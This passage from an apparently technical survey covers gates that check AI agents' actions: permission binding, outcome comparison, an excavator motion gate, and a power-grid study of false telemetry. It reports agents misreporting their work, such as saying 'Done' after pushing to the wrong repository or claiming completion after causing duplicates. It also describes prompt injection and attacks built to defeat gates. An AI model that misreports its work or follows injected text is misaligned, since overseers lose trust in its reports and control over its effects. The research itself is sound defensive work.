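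Looser permissions reduced this problem. In a separate run, DeepSeek completed 12 tasks with exact, single-use permissions and 22 when each permission covered a type of request and allowed three uses. Qwen's total rose from 17 to 26. None of the run's 864 attack episodes caused an unsafe effect. Exact binding therefore best suits actions such as the final deletion, where a mistake would be serious and the operator can specify the action fully in advance.

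AID-Guard also raised the median time per action from 2.9 to 6.8 seconds, mostly because of the repeated checks and writes to permanent storage.

### Internet-Drafts on the final check

Three Internet-Drafts from 2026 set out similar rules. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. These three are individual submissions with no standing as standards. An Internet-Draft expires within six months unless its author updates or replaces it, and the IETF says people should cite it only as "work in progress".

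*Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) proposes keeping every action in a "non-effective state" until a final checkpoint allows it. One protected component records the purpose and permitted scope when the input arrives. A second, isolated component checks the action when it is ready to run. The two components' records refer to each other cryptographically, and neither is sufficient alone. The final checkpoint, called the Finality Sink, then determines which tool, parameters and destination the pending action actually uses and compares them with the records. An appendix lists related patent applications, which may matter to anyone adopting the design.

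The other draft by the same author, *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026), lists more fields for binding permission to an action, including the action's digest and destination, a nonce, the policy and revocation versions, and the identity of the final checkpoint. In one example, permission to refund 500 to one customer would not cover another amount or customer. A timeout or network failure can never count as permission. The current version adds a reference implementation and Das's own local speed measurements.

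Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, concentrates on the order of the checks. Schrock works at EMILIA Protocol, Inc. The draft requires this sequence:

```
verify each record
→ match it to the exact action
→ confirm that the evidence is complete
→ check local policy
→ use up or reserve the permission
→ save a record that the action is about to start
→ act
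```

Passing one step never counts as passing the next. For example, a valid signature does not authorize anything by itself. The owner of the affected system sets the requirements, and the agent cannot weaken them. The final checkpoint must build its own description of the action from facts it controls.

Schrock's design uses up the permission before sending the action because a local database usually cannot share a transaction with an outside service. If the system crashes between these steps, the permission may be gone even though nothing has happened. Schrock accepts this risk because returning the permission too early could allow the same effect to happen twice.

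## Checking where the effect occurred

Permission for one exact action doesn't guarantee that the action will change the right thing, or only that thing. The validator therefore has to check whether the intended target changed and whether anything else did. The postcondition for the sample deletion included both checks for the company's own customers and invoices, but it did not cover other places, such as another company's records on the same server.

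An action's footprint is the set of places and records that it should change. Checking for changes outside the footprint is harder than checking inside it, because an action usually has few targets, but the list of things it could change by mistake is open-ended. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which of those things to watch. A misplaced effect usually causes two errors, because the change appears outside the footprint and is missing inside it.

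### What counts as a location

In software, a location is an identifier, such as an account number. In physical work, it can be a measured position, a bounded region, or a particular device.

| Location | Example of a misplaced effect | What the validator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A payment leaves the wrong company account | Account number on the bank's record |
| Customer | A refund goes to someone with the same name | Customer number |
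| Server | An update reaches machine 12 instead of machine 21 | Identifier read from the machine |
| Branch | New code goes to another copy of the project | Repository, branch and version |
| Test or live system | A trial deletion removes real records | The system's identifier and network address |
| Position | A robot arm puts a part 3 cm from its slot | Measured coordinates |
| Region | An excavator drops soil outside the permitted area | Where the soil landed |
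| Device | A command opens the valve in the next room | Serial number, and a flow reading at the right valve |

Names are weak evidence of where an effect occurred, since two customers can share a name and two repositories can each have a branch called "main". Labels such as "test" are also weak evidence, because a test system can be connected to real ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models' actions had reached real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A validator should therefore check what a test system is connected to before the agent starts work in it.

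### A push to the wrong repository

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a coding agent did most of its task properly but pushed its work to the wrong branch. The user wanted it to update a pull request, which is a request that a project accept the changes on a particular branch. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, and the agent had created a new branch in the main repository.

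The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but that changed nothing because it was still using the wrong repository. Eventually it found the mistake and pushed the merged version to the fork. A final check showed that the pull request pointed to that version and had no conflicts.

A gate could have made that final check the first time. The push had succeeded and the tests had passed, so neither result would have revealed the problem. The validator needed to read the pull request and compare its latest version with the one the agent had produced. A check for unexpected changes would also have found the new branch in the main repository.

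Pushing to the right branch isn't always enough either. In another case, an agent pushed a fix to the correct branch and reported that it was "already on that PR", but the project had accepted the pull request more than an hour before the fix existed. In a third, an agent pushed a fix and then reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it came from the previous version, which was still running. For software, a check of where the effect occurred therefore has to include the version.

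Of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 13 credited work to the wrong object and 12 to the wrong version or state. These counts understate how often work ended up in the wrong place, because they classified the push to the wrong repository as unfinished work.

### A valid receipt and the wrong target

An agent can also carry good evidence from one step to the next and still act on the wrong target. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on SafeActBench, a set of 656 simulated cases. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol had to turn on diagnostic logging for a service called `admin-api` and then create a task to validate the change. The first step succeeded and returned a revision number. The agent copied that number correctly into its second request but gave the change's reference number, `CHG-DIAG-013`, in place of the service's name. The simulator rejected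 the request.

A gate therefore has to compare both the target in the request and the receipt with what the user approved. In the simulation, the correct value came from a case specification that the agent could not see. In a real system, the operator has to supply it, because a service may accept any correctly formatted reference number.

Lin and colleagues apply the same rule to evidence that an agent gathers before acting. Suppose a customer has two charges of $49.99 and the agent looks up only the first. It has not established the amount of the second, even though its guess would be correct. In their scoring, an action *a* has support only if the agent has established every requirement in its list *R*(*a*) beforehand, from evidence about the right record in its current state:

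Supported(*a*) ⟺ every *r* in *R*(*a*) is established before *a*

Ordinary code can apply this rule fairly reliably once someone has written the requirements. The scoring program rejected all 20 test cases with evidence about the wrong record and all 30 with outdated evidence. When people reviewed 300 of its decisions on real agent runs, they disagreed with three of 150 acceptances and two of 150 rejections.

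The agents probably acted too early far more often than they acted on the wrong target. In between 37% and 67% of the runs that attempted an action, the agent acted before completing the required investigation. When agents completed it first, nine of the ten combinations of model and agent software succeeded at least 93% of the time in tasks with a single action. Lin and colleagues chose the logging case as an illustration, so it does not show how often agents act on the wrong target.

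### Comparing the whole outcome with the approved one

Checking a request's target cannot show what else the request will change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Harbin Institute of Technology, describes EffectMatch, a system that looks for these extra changes. In the paper's main example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right command and the database reports success. But the change also sets off a trigger, a rule that runs automatically when a record changes, and the trigger creates a notification that nobody approved.

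EffectMatch compares two lists. The approved outcome, *A*, contains every lasting change that the company accepts for this action. The company's application writes it before the action starts, using the request, the current data and the business rules. The observed outcome, *E*, contains the changes that actually occurred. For the invoice:

```
A = { invoice 4711: pending → paid }
E = { invoice 4711: pending → paid,  new notification for 4711 }
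```

The result of the comparison is "exact" if the two lists match and the system has evidence that *E* is complete, "diverged" if *E* is complete but the lists differ, and "indeterminate" if the system cannot establish that *E* is complete. Later work can continue only if the result is exact. The comparison answers both questions about location because it finds unplanned changes, which are in *E* but not *A*, and intended changes that didn't happen, which are in *A* but not *E*.

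Making *E* complete is the hard part. Before the action starts, EffectMatch checks every route by which the command could leave a lasting change, such as a write to another table or a connection to another computer. It must be able to observe or block each route, and it stops the action if it cannot classify one. For the database tasks, the operator registered between 11 and 13 tables, including some that the task had no reason to touch. When Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the extra write out of *E*, the system accepted the faulty result in all 20 runs. Any harm that the gate does not measure can get through in the same way, even if the comparison is exact.

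Comparing values catches errors that counting writes to each table misses, such as one wrong name in an import of 200 customers. In one test, a customer wanted to cancel an unshipped phone case and keep the phone from the same order, which had already arrived. The approved outcome included a refund of 35, and EffectMatch rejected an otherwise correct result with a refund of 36.

### What happens to an unplanned change

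The response depends on whether the system can inspect a change before it becomes permanent. In a database such as PostgreSQL, EffectMatch runs the command inside a transaction that it holds open. If the comparison finds the extra notification, EffectMatch cancels the transaction, which leaves the invoice pending and creates no notification. It also saves the rejection so a program that starts later cannot treat the database's earlier success message as permission to continue.

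Many outside services offer no such pause. EffectMatch can restrict the request and read the result afterwards, but by then any unplanned change has already happened. It records how the result differs from the plan and blocks the steps that depend on the action. It does not undo the change, because trying to reverse it would be a new action with its own effects and would need its own approval.

If a clean action and one with a hidden effect look the same when requested, no check of the request alone can tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues showed this with 38 pairs of cases. The information available before the action was identical within each pair, but one action had a hidden effect. GPT-5.6 Sol approved eight pairs and withheld approval from 30, so it allowed eight hidden effects and blocked 30 harmless actions. More caution would have blocked more hidden effects, but also more harmless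 actions. Comparing the outcomes after execution sorted all 76 cases correctly.

### How well EffectMatch worked

The main tests used public collections of database and business tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran each task normally and with deliberate faults, such as a missing write, a repeated write, a wrong value or a change to an unrelated field. They compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with a simpler safeguard. For the database tasks, the safeguard checked which tables each command named. For the business tasks, it discarded the result whenever a tool reported an error.

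| Test | Direct execution | Simpler safeguard | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 database tasks: correct results (of 9 normal runs) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 database tasks: wrong results accepted (of 27) | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks: correct results (of 36 normal runs) | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 12 business tasks: wrong results accepted (of 117) | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks: correct results (of 618 normal runs) | 618 | 597 | 618 |
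| 206 business tasks: wrong results accepted (of 492) | 492 | 276 | 0 |

The rule for database commands blocked all nine extra writes that appeared in the command itself, but it missed those made by triggers because the command looked the same with or without them. In the 12 business tasks, 27 runs repeated a write but still ended in the right state. EffectMatch accepted all 27, while the error-based safeguard discarded 12.

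The zeros in the last column show that the comparison works when someone supplies the right answer and the fault lies within the registered area, but not how easily an operator can supply that answer. For the 206 tasks, it came from an earlier successful run of the same task, which an operator would not normally have. For the other 15, Zhang and colleagues wrote the approved outcomes by hand, choosing business tasks whose requests left no choices open. Even so, one database task had instructions that implied nine employees and a closing sentence that gave ten, so they had to choose between the two numbers. They implemented only three of the 21 database tasks in that collection.

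Goal checks don't fill this gap because they usually cover only what the user wanted. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added an unrequested reminder to simple phone tasks, such as turning off the Wi-Fi. All 12 runs with the extra reminder passed the benchmark's own checks, but EffectMatch rejected them all.

The tests with live agents provide little evidence of how many mistakes EffectMatch would catch in practice, because every run produced the right changes. Three agent configurations worked on six tasks, making 54 runs with EffectMatch and 54 without. In three of the runs with EffectMatch, the system did not save the correct result because the agent stopped without triggering the last check. The researchers fixed this, and the three repeat runs succeeded. They also had to let the identifiers of new shopping-cart items differ from the approved ones, since the shop assigns its own.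 Without such exceptions, an exact comparison would reject harmless differences.

A version for GitHub, a code-sharing site, shows how narrow a location check can be. It read back five fields of an issue (an entry in a project's list of problems and requests), including the title and labels. It detected all 40 changed titles, but it could not identify who had changed them and did not check other issues.

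EffectMatch added little delay. Across 18 business tasks, the median task took 4.35 times as long with EffectMatch, but that was only about one extra millisecond because the simulated tools were so fast. For a PostgreSQL operation with five changes, checking the possible routes raised the median time from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Neither figure includes the time the model takes to run. Locking may cause a longer delay, because EffectMatch locks every registered table until it accepts or cancels the action, and other programs that need to write to those tables have to wait. For a deletion of 990,000 records, that wait could matter more than the time spent on the comparison.

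### An excavator with a permitted dumping area

An excavator cannot take back soil that has left its bucket, unlike a database, which can hold a change for inspection. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore concentrate on controlling the excavator's movement. They tested their system only in simulation, with a language model directing an excavator of about 30 tonnes.

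The operator first sets the regions where the machine may dump soil, the kinds of movement it may make and limits such as speed. The model proposes a movement and a destination. A separate trusted program then calculates the exact motion, and a gateway issues a permission that works once and covers only that motion. Just before the machine moves, the gateway checks that the motion is still the approved one and that the destination is still open. It also compares the measured angles of the swing, boom, arm and bucket with those at the start of the planned motion. If *u* is the set of measured angles and *u*₀ the planned set, the machine may start only if:

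max |*u* − *u*₀| ≤ *ρ*

The tolerance *ρ* was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5° to 6.6°. Some tolerance is necessary because a loaded arm drifts slightly while it waits. The arm drifted in all 52 delayed starts in the tests with loaded buckets, so a gate requiring identical angles would have blocked every one. During the motion, a monitor compares the measured and planned angles every 10 milliseconds and also checks that the permission still holds.

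Heydari Shahna and colleagues tried to send full loads to the wrong place in four simulated digging jobs. In one attack, misleading text in the model's input led it to choose a dumping point outside the site. A gate that checked only whether the machine could physically make the movement allowed it. In another attack, the gateway received approval for one dumping area with a motion that would have been acceptable for a different area. Every simpler gate tested against this attack allowed the motion. The full system rejected both attacks and left no soil in the wrong place.

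Closing the site after the motion had begun was harder to handle. Without monitoring, the machine dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil into the closed area. With monitoring, it dropped none if the site closed before dumping began, but up to 0.33 cubic metres if dumping was under way. Immediately freezing the arm reduced that maximum to 0.24 cubic metres. However, when the site closed while the loaded arm was still swinging, freezing made it swing back by as much as 25°, while the full system's planned stop limited the swing back to 0.05°. The simulation paused the excavator while the computer worked out how to stop, which typically took 142 milliseconds, whereas a real machine would keep moving during that time.

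The gateway does not track the soil. The simulator logged where each load landed, but the researchers used those records only to score the experiment. The gateway controls the arm's angles, and the soil should fall below the bucket, but wet soil might stick and fall out later over the wrong area. The experiment is strong evidence that a gate can control where a simulated machine moves, but it did not test whether a gate can confirm where a real load landed.

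The tolerance does not ensure that the bucket stays inside the boundary either, because Heydari Shahna and colleagues derived it from the mechanical limits of the joints and cylinders. At a reach of 9 metres, a swing error of 0.1 radians moves the bucket by about 90 cm. The measured errors stayed below 0.07 radians, but an operator with a narrow dumping area would need a tighter limit or a wide margin inside the area's edge.

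### When the position itself is wrong

The excavator system treats its position readings as correct and its base as stationary. Joint sensors measure the angles between parts of the machine, so the system also needs the position and heading of the base to work out where the bucket is on the site. If the tracks slip and the machine turns by 1°, a bucket 9 metres away will be about 16 cm from its calculated position, even though every joint reading is correct.

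A device can sign its position with a key stored in protected hardware, but as with any signed record, the signature would not show whether the position is correct. Satellite positioning can go wrong when signals bounce off a building before reaching the receiver, or when someone nearby transmits false ones. Someone could also move the signing device from one machine to another.

Two satellite receivers on the same excavator could both accept the same false signal, but a fixed camera that can see the machine and a surveyed marker does not depend on that signal. (Choosing where to measure is a harder problem on a power grid, where a change at one point affects readings at many others.)

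The validator could compare laser scans of the ground from before and after the excavator dumps a load. The scans would show whether the soil arrived in the permitted area and whether any fell in the strip around it. The gate should also allow for the scanner's error. If the scanner can be wrong by 20 cm, soil that appears 10 cm inside the boundary may be outside it, so the next phase should stay closed until a better measurement shows which side the soil is on.

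## When the agent and the gate rely on the same evidence: a power-grid experiment

If an agent plans an action using false data and the gate checks the action against the same data, the gate will probably approve it. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, measured how often this happens on a power grid and how much separate meters help. The study is a single-author preprint conducted entirely in simulation.

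### A request to export more solar power

Homes and businesses with solar panels can export spare electricity to the local network, which raises the voltage on nearby lines. Network operators therefore limit how much each solar system may export. *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (Kuiper, 2024) explains that the main constraints are voltage and heat. It adds that operators long set fixed, very cautious limits because they could see little of the conditions on their lines. Some operators now adjust the limits as conditions change. Endeavour Energy's *Flexible exports* states that adjustable limits will be the default for eligible new and upgraded solar systems from November 2026.

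In Xia's task, an agent asks to let a group of solar units export more power. A gate must judge whether the voltage will rise more than 5% above its normal value. On a 120-volt supply, for example, the limit would be 126 volts.

Xia used the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local power network (a bus is a connection point), with 26 solar systems attached. Each of the 1,654 test requests would bring the voltage to within about 1% of the limit, so small errors mattered. The simulator hid the true voltages from both the agent and the gate and used them only to score the decisions.

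### Why the gate agrees with the agent

An operator does not have a live measurement at every point in the network. A program called a state estimator fills the gaps by finding the voltages that best fit the available measurements and the records of how the network is connected. Many of those measurements are telemetry, the readings that the solar units send in.

The ordinary gate in the study starts from this estimate and uses a computer model of the network to predict how far the request would raise the voltage. It approves the request if the predicted voltage is below the limit. It also runs standard tests for measurements that are inconsistent with the others.

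Suppose the true voltage at the end of a street is 125.3 volts, but false telemetry makes the estimator put it at 124.8. The request would raise the voltage by 0.9 volts. The agent calculates a final voltage of 125.7 and asks for approval. The gate repeats the calculation, gets the same result, and approves. The voltage then rises to 126.2, which is over the limit. The gate's arithmetic was correct, and a stricter or more detailed model would have given the same answer. The tests for bad measurements may also miss the false readings, because few other instruments cover the same points and could contradict them.

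Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula that shows why adding more checkers does not solve this. Let *γ* be the chance that something the checkers share, such as a data connection, makes them all miss a fault. Let *q* be the chance that each one misses it for reasons of its own. The chance that the fault gets past *k* checkers is:

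*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*^*k*

If *γ* is 5% and *q* is 10%, one checker misses 14.5% of faults and two together miss about 6%. Adding more checkers never brings the miss rate below 5%.

*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026), another single-author simulation, describes an earlier grid gate that released no unsafe actions in 500 trials under attack. But the trials used the gate's own network model to classify actions as unsafe, so the gate could hardly have failed this test. It accepted 30.09% of unsafe actions when the real power lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, and 5.63% when the loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%.

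### A gate with evidence of its own

Xia's alternative adds two checks, which run only if the ordinary gate has approved the request. The first uses the electricity meters that utilities install at customers' premises, which report through a different channel from the solar units. The gate reads four of them and applies a simple test to each:

```
measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ limit
```

In the example, the meter would show about 125.3 volts. Adding 0.9 gives 126.2, and the gate rejects the request.

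The gate chooses the four meters at the points where the model predicts the action will raise voltage the most. Choosing the points with the highest estimated voltage instead increased the share of unsafe requests that passed the meter check from 3.2% to 15%, because false telemetry can lower the estimate at a point where the true voltage is high.

The second check is a bounded probe. The gate lets the solar units make a quarter or half of the requested change, reads the meters again and compares the observed rise with the prediction. If the model predicts that half the change will add 0.45 volts and the meters show 0.7, the model is wrong about this part of the network and the gate withholds the rest of the change. The probe is a small case of staged authorization, since permission for the rest depends on the measured effect of the first part.

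The two checks address different errors. The meter reading replaces the estimated starting voltage, and the probe tests the predicted rise.

### Results under false telemetry

With correct data, the ordinary gate worked well. It approved 3% of unsafe requests, all of them only slight violations, and rejected 3% of safe ones. Xia then simulated an attacker who knew the network and the ordinary gate in detail and could falsify the telemetry from all the solar units.

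| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with correct data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 3% |
| With a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| With a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Applies the meter test to fresh readings from the solar units | 82% | 18% |
| Checks only that the separate meters roughly fit the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculates the final voltage from the separate meters | 3.2% | 21% |
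| Probe only | 94% | 3% |
| Separate meters and probe | 3.1% | 22% |

Safety margins failed because an attacker who knows the margin can allow for it, and because most safe requests in this test were too close to the limit to pass. Asking the solar units for their readings again mostly produced the same false values. The probe alone did almost nothing because the attack had falsified the starting voltage but left the predicted rise nearly correct.

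The difference between 58% and 3.2% comes entirely from how the gate used the same four readings. If the gate checks whether a reading fits the estimate, its decision still depends on the estimate, and ordinary meter error can hide a discrepancy large enough to matter. Recalculating from the reading removes that dependence.

The full independent gate approved none of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, while the ordinary gate approved 83% of them. The 3.1% figure is based on 147 unsafe requests and has a 95% confidence interval from 1.3% to 7.3%.

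22% of safe requests is a lot to reject, but the requests were unusually difficult. The meter check alone rejected 56% of safe requests that came within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. An operator could use the extra checks only for requests close to the limit.

These results do not show how likely such an attack is. The security company Forescout (2025) reported 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of the ten leading makers of solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. That makes false telemetry plausible, but controlling every unit's readings would be much harder than controlling some. In the experiment, when the attacker controlled only the requesting company's telemetry, the ordinary gate approved 39% of unsafe requests and the independent gate approved 3%.

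### Overruling false data or averaging with it

An engineer might reasonably feed the four meter readings into the state estimator, since it exists to combine measurements. Xia compared this with the direct check after setting both to reject about 10% of safe requests on one half of the cases. On the other half, the direct check approved 8% of unsafe requests and the estimator 32%. (Both rejected more safe requests there than intended, between 15% and 18%, but the difference between them was not significant.)

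The estimator did worse because it finds the voltages that best fit all the data, and it treated the false readings as about as accurate as the true ones. Four true readings therefore typically removed only 16% of the error. Even with 16 meters, the estimator approved 15% of unsafe requests, about the same share as the direct check did with one meter.

Giving the solar units' data much less weight in the estimator nearly closed the gap, with 10.4% of unsafe requests approved, but the operator must know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only one company's telemetry, the reweighted estimator did better than the direct meter check because it could still use the remaining true readings. The direct check therefore suits cases where one whole source may be false.

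### Attacks designed for each gate

In the main test, the attacker targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate's rules and settings, including which meters the gate would read, but not their readings. For each gate, the attacker picked the most promising of 18 candidate attacks, and Xia scored the results on 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

At first, the independent gate approved 87% of unsafe requests. Its meter readings were sound, but its prediction of the rise still depended partly on the solar units' own reports. Xia changed the model to use the operator's commands to the units instead. When the data were correct, this change made almost no difference to the predictions.

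After the repair, the independent gate approved 20% of unsafe requests, compared with 78% for the estimator with meter readings and 36% for the reweighted estimator. Most of the unsafe requests the independent gate approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. It approved 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, while the ordinary estimator with the same readings approved 43%.

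For an attacker who knows about the gate, 20% is a better guide than 3.1%, but it is not an upper bound because a wider search might find stronger attacks. The 87% result also shows that a gate described as "independent" can still share evidence with the agent. Xia had designed the gate specifically to avoid this, but missed one shared input until an attack exposed it. Tracing a gate's evidence to its source therefore has to include the values used in its prediction.

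### When the records are wrong

The agent and the gate can share an error even if nobody attacks the network. Local networks usually deliver power on three wires, called phases, and the operator's records list which phase each customer and solar unit is on. If a listed phase is wrong, the model predicts the voltage rise on the wrong wire.

Separate meters help less when phase labels are wrong, because the gate uses the same records to work out which phase a meter is on. In this case, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests. The meter check reduced this to 28%, the probe alone to 21%, and the two together to 12%. The probe helped more than it did under false telemetry because the prediction itself was now wrong.

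Many of the remaining errors passed because the probe was too small. When the probe was a quarter of the full change, the gap between the observed and predicted rise was often hard to distinguish from meter error. In a later test, 44 of the 135 changes that the gate accepted after a quarter-size probe were unsafe, compared with one of the 119 it accepted after a half-size probe. Some of that difference may come from the requests, since a smaller probe suits those with less room below the limit.

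A larger probe also has a larger effect on the grid. The gate's probes never pushed the voltage over the limit when the records were correct, but they did in 0.1% of trials when the phase labels were wrong. A probe therefore needs its own safety limit, and its effects count as part of the task.

### Runs with language-model agents

So far, the agent had been a fixed source of requests. Xia also ran three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, with tools for reading the estimate, running the network model, reading customer meters and making a probe. In some runs, a note in the data stated that verification was not required. The table counts the unsafe requests that led to a violation when there was no gate:

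| Agent | False telemetry (of 29) | False telemetry and the note (of 29) | Wrong phase labels (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that trusts the estimate | 29 | 29 | 13 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xia had predicted that the models would fail as the ordinary gate did. Instead, they read the customer meters in 89% to 100% of runs without being told to, found that the readings were higher than the estimate, and reduced or refused the request. The tools made this easier by listing the meters and labelling where each value came from, and an agent that had to find a second source itself might not look for one.

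Because of the note, Haiku read no meters before two unsafe approvals. Sonnet read 12 meters before its one unsafe approval, but all were beside the solar units, not where the model predicted the largest rise. Placing the independent gate after the agents' decisions removed seven of the eight violations in the table for the three models, and the eighth involved wrong phase labels.

The models' caution also meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the power requested when the data were correct and the request was safe. The trusting script with the independent gate behind it released 96%, although one or two unsafe requests still got through in each condition.

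In a final test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate's checker as a tool. When the checker was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 violations in 164 unsafe cases with the optional checker and 12 with the compulsory one, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could explain these differences. Almost all the violations came from changes that the checker had wrongly accepted. A script that never used the checker caused 72 violations when it was optional and none when it was compulsory, but in the compulsory case the script could not release any power. Enforcement therefore matters most for agents that would skip the check, and the operator gains more by improving the checker if agents already use it.

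The models came from one company, each condition had at most 50 cases, and the attacks did not adapt to the agents' habits. Other agents may be less careful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents reported 91% of obvious tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked reasonable.

### Shared evidence outside the grid

The closest test in software comes from Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*. Their simulated agents restarted jobs, changed access rights and altered databases, sometimes on the basis of outdated data. Two small language models had to approve each action. The researchers varied whether the second check used a different model, a different source of data, or both, and measured how many of 849 unsafe actions passed:

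| | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source helped much more than changing the model, which supports Xia's main finding in a very different setting. But when every source was out of date, two models with separate sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe actions.

An independent source also does not help a validator that cannot interpret it. In a test on financial questions, one of the two validator models rejected every answer. The other approved 17% of wrong answers when it read the corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one.

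Some software can check the complete safety condition in the same transaction as the change, which is better than relying on a second source of evidence. Zheng and colleagues also tested a real database that did this, and it allowed no unsafe effects in 216 trials. A grid operator cannot do the same, because the final voltage does not exist until the power flows.

*Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a close parallel to the phase-label problem. Rovai's company had compared two public satellite catalogues and counted the objects that one listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. Two programs, written in different languages and working from different forms of the data, both found 932 such objects. The correct figure was about 220. Both programs had imported the same list of status codes, which treated "docked", for example,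 as "still in orbit", even for spacecraft that had later landed.

Asking a language model for an independent check did not fix this. When Rovai showed three models the faulty program and asked for a second way to count, 72 of 75 attempts returned 932 again. Even with the catalogue's own definitions, 29 of 30 attempts gave the wrong number. This is one incident in one company's data, but it shows that an independent check needs its own interpretation of the data as well as its own source. On the grid, that could mean sending someone to check which phase a meter is on.

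Xia's gate also benefits from meters that are already paid for. FERC's *2025 Assessment of Demand Response and Advanced Metering* (2025), a staff report from the US energy regulator, classes 76.8% of the country's electricity meters as advanced at the end of 2023, but only 25.4% of New England's. A meter can qualify as advanced with hourly readings delivered once a day, which would be too slow for this gate. Even reading a suitable meter on demand takes minutes, according to Xia.

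The error rates also depend on the number and accuracy of the meters. Under false telemetry, the gate approved 19% of unsafe requests with one meter, 3% with four and 0.2% with sixteen. But each extra reading is another chance for meter error to block a safe request, and the share of safe requests rejected rose from 11% with one meter to 37% with sixteen. More accurate meters reduced both kinds of error. When the fixed error fell from 0.5% to 0.1%, the share of unsafe requests approved by the meter check fell from 4.0% to 1.4%, and the share of safe requests it rejected fell from 36% to 9%. In a field without cheap, accurate instruments, an operator would have to accept more unsafe approvals, accept more rejections of safe requests, or pay for better measurements.

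The probe can be used for other actions only if the agent can divide them and a small part predicts the rest. Exporting half the solar power raises the voltage by roughly half as much, so the model can predict the meter readings. In the database migration, deleting 10,000 customers is a similar trial, but it can reveal a fault only if the fault affects some of those customers.

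## Outcomes that are delayed, partial or unknown

A sample deletion or a probe is useful only if the validator can find out what it did. Sometimes an agent sends an action and gets no clear answer, which Praxa would record as "uncertain". If the reply to a $1,500 invoice payment is lost and the agent assumes the payment failed, it may pay the supplier twice. If the gate assumes the payment succeeded, it may let the agent mark the invoice as settled when no money has moved.

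Asking the service may not settle the matter. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, point out that an answer of "not found" fits three situations. The request may have failed for good, it may still be in progress, or it may have taken effect without showing up in the records yet. Paying again is right in the first situation and wrong in the other two. Their rule for a justified retry amounts to this:

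```
retry only if
    the service guarantees that a repeat will have no second effect
 or the first attempt has ended without any effect
    in every situation that fits the evidence
```

A retry that breaks this rule may still turn out well, but only because the first request happened to fail.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a single-author preprint, measured how often agents cause duplicates in simulated services such as billing and email. The instructions told the agents to do everything exactly once. Six frontier models handled one kind of fault almost perfectly and two others badly:

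| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

In the first two cases, the agent received a timeout. In the third, it received an ordinary success message, so nothing prompted it to check. Across all models, agents reported the task complete in 90% of the runs where they had caused a duplicate.

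### An identifier that makes a repeat harmless

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request. If the service receives the same key again, it returns the first result instead of acting again. Unlike a nonce, which blocks a second use, an idempotency key lets the broker repeat a request safely.

The protection has limits. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* states that the payment service rejects a repeated key if the request details have changed. It also states that keys may be removed once they are at least 24 hours old, and that reusing a removed key starts a new payment. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. A broker that retries a morning payment in the evening could therefore be safe with Stripe but pay twice with Chargebee.

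Li tested making every action accept a key. With four models, duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double delivery. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

The broker should therefore create the key, save it and reuse it for every attempt at the same action. Some keys include a time interval, so recomputing them in a later interval would give a different key. Mansoor and colleagues, for example, compute theirs from the agent's identity, the action, its details and a time interval.

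Letting the model choose which key to retry with is risky. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, the prompt contained the correct key and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the service supports it. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) tested two small open models on 12 simulated tasks in which the reply to a successful action was lost. Blind retries caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Adding keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 services supported them. With keys, those three, which included a subscription renewal and a wire transfer, had no duplicates.

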